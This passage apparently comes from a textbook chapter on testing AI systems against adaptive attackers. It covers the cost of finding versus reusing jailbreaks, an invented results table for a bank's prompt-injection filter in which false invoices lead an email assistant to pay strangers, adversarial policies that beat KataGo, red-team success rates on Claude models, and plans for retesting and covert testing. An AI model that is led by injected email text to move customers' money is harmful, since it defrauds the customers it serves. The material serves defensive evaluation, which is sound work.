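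Absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to what a particular criminal would spend. Comparisons are more reliable when the same people attack both systems with the same tools and access. In FAR.AI's calculations, Grok stayed cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting the researchers tried. Testers who attack one system after the other can still distort the comparison by applying what they learned from the first to the second, so half of them should start with each system.

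The other half of the objection is that an attack takes much less effort once somebody shares it. The 10-minute jailbreak in the Institute's comparison was quick because its inventor had already done the work. If an attack costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that attackers can use a published one until it is fixed. A high discovery cost still delays attacks and discourages people who work alone.

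Testers should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it, much as the ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks does. Anthropic also separates the two in a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale has scores for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, how easily they can turn it into a working attack, how much it adds to the tools they already have, and how many kinds of task it works on. The total determines a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools scores 0 overall, however easy it is to obtain and use. For example, a model that could find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been dangerous in December 2021, but ordinary scanners find it today.

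A results table should report the ease of an attack separately from the harm it does, because a combined score would count effort twice. The table should also describe the harm concretely. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the jailbreak's severity was still in dispute, and Anthropic called it potentially narrow. An attack success rate could not have settled the dispute, because it doesn't show what the successful attacks allowed people to do.

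### A results table

The bank from the chapter on language models wanted to know whether a new filter would protect an assistant that reads customers' email. Suppose the bank has now run the first round of its test, giving each attacker ten hours at $140 an hour. The results below are invented.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests left unfinished | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) |
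| Attackers' skill and access | 30 people with contest experience, who see the agent's steps | 30 similar people, same access |
| Attempts | 500 each, 15,000 in total | 500 each, 15,000 in total |
| Successes, all attack types | 600 (4%) | 75 (0.5%) |
| Worst attack type | False invoice, 120 of 500 (24%) | False invoice, 30 of 500 (6%) |
| People with at least one success | 27 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Cost to first success | 4 hours, $560 | 20 hours, $2,800 |
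| Cost once somebody shares the attack | 5 minutes, $12 | 5 minutes, $12 |
| Worst harm | Assistant pays a stranger $5,000 | Assistant pays a stranger $5,000 |

The time to first success includes the hours spent by people who never succeeded. With the filter, 12 people succeeded after a combined 60 hours, and the other 18 spent their full ten hours each, or 180 hours, without succeeding. The total is 240 hours for 12 first successes.

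The table also shows why the bank shouldn't rely on the formula for repeated attempts. At 0.5% per attempt, about 28 of the 30 people should have succeeded at least once in 500 attempts. Only 12 did, so a few skilled people account for most of the risk. The filter makes a first success five times as expensive, but that advantage disappears when one of those people publishes an attack.

Whether the filter is worth having depends on how many attacks the bank receives. The bank may not know that number, but it can work out the break-even point. If each unfinished request costs $2, and the filter raises the share of honest requests left unfinished by 1.5 percentage points, it costs 3 cents per honest request. It also lowers the attack success rate by 3.5 points. At $5,000 per successful attack, that saves an average of $175 per attempt. The filter therefore pays for itself if more than about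 one message in 5,800 is an attack. If attackers all use the false invoice, the filter saves an average of $900 per attempt and breaks even at about one attack in 30,000 messages.

The bank should also check how much random variation could change the answer. With 1,000 honest requests on each side, the true difference in unfinished requests could be from about zero to 3.2 percentage points. Cisco, which tests models for security, has proposed a release rule that allows for this kind of uncertainty. Under the rule, it would hold back a new model if the success rate of one of the most effective attack methods rose by more than three points, a threshold based on the widest margin of error in its single-message tests. For the bank, even a difference of 3.2 points would move the break-even point only to about one attack in 2,700 messages. If the bank is confident that attacks are more frequent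 than that, it can install the filter without paying for a larger test of honest requests.

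## Retesting after a repair or a change in behaviour

The bank's results come from one filter, attacked by 30 people in a single round. Once the filter is in use, the bank will train it to catch the false invoice, and attackers will look for another way past it. People who failed will copy those who succeeded. Customers may also reword their emails to stop the filter from delaying the emails. These changes make the results less accurate over time, so the bank has to plan further tests when it installs the filter.

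### How a model changes the data it will meet

Ordinary risk assumes that inputs come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when somebody uses a model with settings θ. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Gaming a classifier is a special case of performative prediction.

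Developers who see errors rising usually retrain on recent data, but the new model changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ* = the θ with the lowest expected loss on data from D(θ*)

Suppose an honest score of 50 separates loan applicants who will repay from those who won't. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every applicant inflates their score by half the distance between the announced cut-off and 40. The best cut-off for the new data is 50 plus whatever people added:

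next cut-off = 50 + (current cut-off − 40) / 2

With a cut-off of 50, people add 5 points, so the lender retrains and moves to 55. People then add 7.5 points, and the cut-off goes to 57.5, then 58.75, and so on towards 60. At 60 they add 10 points and retraining gives 60 again, so that model is stable. If people instead added 1.2 times the distance, the cut-off would go from 50 to 62, 76.4 and 93.7 without settling. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model.

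A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. At a cut-off of 60, the lender is as accurate as it was before anyone inflated a score, but honest applicants need ten extra points. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable model end up with the one that has the highest performative risk.

The theory also assumes that people always respond to the same model in the same way. That is doubtful for people who act strategically, because they may need weeks to discover a weakness and tell their friends. For example, more commuters can learn that a car always brakes even while its software stays the same. So if errors stop rising after a retraining, that is weak evidence that people have stopped adapting.

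Some changes in the data are not caused by the model. A recession would lower applicants' scores whatever the cut-off, and retraining the model would not cause another one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting the changes that a model does cause.

### Repairing a superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself, so its training opponent played to win but had the same blind spots.

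Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, with unlimited games against a frozen copy. The first version of this attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program. The repaired program was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it. A tester who only replayed the known attack would have judged the repair a success.

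The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without lookahead. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7% of games. Yet the attacker played Go badly. According to the project's page *Human games*, a novice on the research team beat it easily.

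People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server, and won again after giving it a head start of nine stones. He also won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a program the attacker had not trained against.

For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won his first official game against KataGo in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, as 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) reports. Shin and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo, so their wins are not strictly comparable. But Pelrine overcame the enormous disadvantage of giving the program a nine-stone head start because he knew a specific weakness in it.

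### Three defences against new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. They later added positions that online players had found, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024). The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 the repaired program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without looking ahead. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions.

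In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, to find out whether KataGo's design caused the weakness.

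| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on known positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
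| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily defend against once it is explained. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general idea. Because the third defence also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training these programs only by having them play against themselves.

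The defences still helped. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched more, and further training hardly helped the attacker. All the attackers could play unlimited games against a program that never changed, which is more like practising on a phone they own than attacking a service that can block them. The versions tested are more than two years old, so the win rates don't describe KataGo today.

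Known attacks took relatively little computing to stop. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

### What to include in a retest

The Go experiments suggest four parts for a retest. First, the tester replays the old attack to check that the repair works at all. One group of attackers then tries to adapt the old attack. A second group starts afresh without seeing it, because people who begin with a method that used to work may only look for variations on it. Tseng and colleagues found the trick with the two stones by starting from an early, half-trained attacker instead of the finished one. Finally, the tester repeats the test with honest users, since the repair may have made the system worse for them.

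A retest should run the repaired system with the same settings as in real use. One attacker won 81% of games against KataGo when it searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A developer who tested only at 4,096 would have reported the 4% win rate.

A new version needs a retest even if nobody has tried to repair anything. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 2.72% against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. With simple persuasion in a single message, the rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The rate for a more elaborate attack also rose overall, but in the child safety category it fell by more than half. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5, which accounts for much of the increase with the elaborate attack but not for the increase with persuasion.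 A buyer who relied on the test of Fable 5 would have missed both the increases and the improvement in child safety.

### Why incident counts mislead

After release, a developer can count the incidents that people report. This count depends on how many attacks there are, how many succeed and how many of the successes anybody notices:

reported incidents = attacks × success rate × share of successes noticed

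In this invented example, attackers learn a method that works better and leaves fewer traces.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Successes that somebody noticed | 50 (50%) | 40 (20%) |

The reported incidents fall by a fifth while the successful attacks double.

A useful log records every suspected attempt, including failed ones, with the system version, the type of trick and the outcome. It also records the total number of logins, rides or messages, because a service that doubles in size will probably attract more attacks. Developers should report how often attacks occur separately from how often they succeed. If attacks become more common, the developer may need more staff or a limit on attempts, but if a larger share succeed, the old test result no longer holds.

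The success rate in the log will usually be too low, because the log leaves out successful attempts that nobody noticed. Facebook's removal figures for the Christchurch video had the same gap. Here too, checking a random sample of accepted cases helps to find some of the missing successes.

The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require continuous monitoring and reporting of this general kind while vehicles are in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

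### Covert tests and rewards for reporting

In a covert test, people hired by the developer attack the live system without telling the staff who run it. Staff who expect a test pay more attention than usual, and a system may treat a known test account differently.

Covert tests can also show how many successful attacks go unnoticed. Suppose covert testers succeed 100 times in the second month above and staff notice 20 of these successes. The 40 real incidents that staff noticed that month would then suggest about 200 successful real attacks. With a sample of 100, though, the share noticed could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which would mean between about 140 and 315 successful real attacks. The real number may be higher still, because hired testers tend to use tricks that the company already knows about.

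A few managers must know about the test so that they can stop it, and testers need written permission to show if somebody catches them. Testers should use invented customers and their own accounts. A covert test of an age check could involve teenagers with parental consent, but no covert test should involve stepping in front of a moving car.

Each round should repeat some earlier attacks and leave the testers free to invent others.

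Developers can also pay outsiders who report failures, through a permanent bug bounty or recurring contests like those for prompt injection. They should promise not to prosecute people who follow the rules, and should pay for new variations on attacks they have already patched. Paying only for completely new ideas would have discouraged people from reporting most of the later attacks on KataGo.

The number of reports depends on the size of the reward and on how many people are looking, so it doesn't measure security. Some attackers will never report anything. A seller of approved accounts who can earn €5,000 from a method won't give it up for a €200 reward. A bounty works better for pranksters and hobbyists, who may enjoy the recognition as much as the money.

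### Deciding in advance when to retest

After an incident, the people who have to decide whether to withdraw a system often have good reasons to keep it running. It is easier to agree on the conditions beforehand. The bank could adopt these rules for its email assistant:

| What happens | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model, the filter or the assistant's powers | Runs a full retest before release |
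| Somebody reports or publishes a working attack | Replays it the same day and has attackers adapt it within two weeks |
| Covert testers succeed at least four times in 200 attempts in a month | Runs a full retest within a month |
| Suspected attacks per million messages triple | Revises the threat model and then retests |
| Six months pass without a full test | Runs one |
| The assistant pays a stranger | Switches off payments until a repaired version passes a full retest |

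The third rule allows for chance. If the true success rate is still 0.5%, the bank should expect one success in 200 attempts. Four or more will occur in only about 2% of months, or one false alarm about every four years. If the rate has risen to 3%, four or more will occur in about 85% of months. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so the testers shouldn't spend the whole month repeating one trick.

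The first rule has a precedent in car safety. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained system as a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again before sending the update to cars.

Under the last rule, the assistant loses one power but keeps running, which is often sufficient. It can still sort customers' email while the bank works on the repair.

### Changing the surroundings instead

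If every repair stops only the attack it was designed for, or if a stricter system would turn away too many honest users, it may be better to change the measures outside the system. But these also affect honest users, so the developer should test them in the same way, ideally by applying each one to a random half of users and counting how many of them still get what they came for.

Penalties work only if somebody can identify the attacker and has the power to punish them. In Denver, prosecutors doubted that the man who egged Waymo's cars had committed a crime. A company can ban attackers itself, but it will also ban some honest users by mistake. Suppose a service has a million honest users and 1,000 attackers, and its detector flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of the honest users. Banning everyone flagged would remove 900 attackers and 1,000 honest users. When more than half of the flagged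 users are honest, a warning or a short suspension is more reasonable than a ban.

Rate limits slow down attackers who learn by trial and error. With a limit of ten attempts a day, 100 attempts take ten days instead of an afternoon. Most honest users will never notice the limit, but somebody whose face the camera keeps rejecting may run out of attempts, so the developer should look at who reaches the limit as well as how many do. The limit achieves little if an attacker can open another account for free.

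An identity requirement makes extra accounts harder to get, which strengthens penalties and rate limits. It also excludes people without documents and discourages some who have them. If 3% of a million honest applicants gave up at this step, the service would lose 30,000 people, perhaps far more than the attackers it kept out. Asking for identification only before a risky action, such as a large payment, may be enough.

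Human backup helps when a person can notice something the system can't. If the system refers 2% of a million cases to reviewers and each case takes three minutes, the reviewers need 1,000 hours and honest users have to wait. Attackers may also flood the reviewers with doubtful cases to cause delays. Reviewers who see hundreds of honest cases in a row may begin to approve everything, so covert tests should include cases that reach them.

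For AI agents, a promising measure is to limit what the agent can do with text from strangers. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adapts again after every repair, found that the two most resistant defences restrict where an agent may get the details for its actions, rather than trying to detect malicious text. The bank could, for instance, let its assistant pay only accounts that the customer has saved. A false invoice could still mislead the assistant, but the money would not reach a new account. Honest customers would have to approve every new supplier themselves, and the bank can measure how often that happens before deciding whether to adopt the restriction.

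### What EU law says about foreseeable misuse

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems based partly on what users can get them to do. The ban covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban applies to providers (companies that develop such systems or have them developed) if producing this material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks reasonable technical safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

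Under the second condition, a provider has to consider what users will foreseeably try and have a way to act on reports. Forbidding such pictures in its terms of use isn't enough. Because the output must be reproducible, a single accidental result presumably matters less than a method that works repeatedly, so a record of how often each successful attack works again would be useful evidence. As Lewis Silkin describes it, the ban sets no maximum attack success rate. Testing with adaptive attackers would be a sensible way to check whether the safeguards are reasonable, but a lenient regulator might accept a static attack set.

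Under a broader duty in Article 9 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to evaluate the risks that may arise from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Amendments in 2026 postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).
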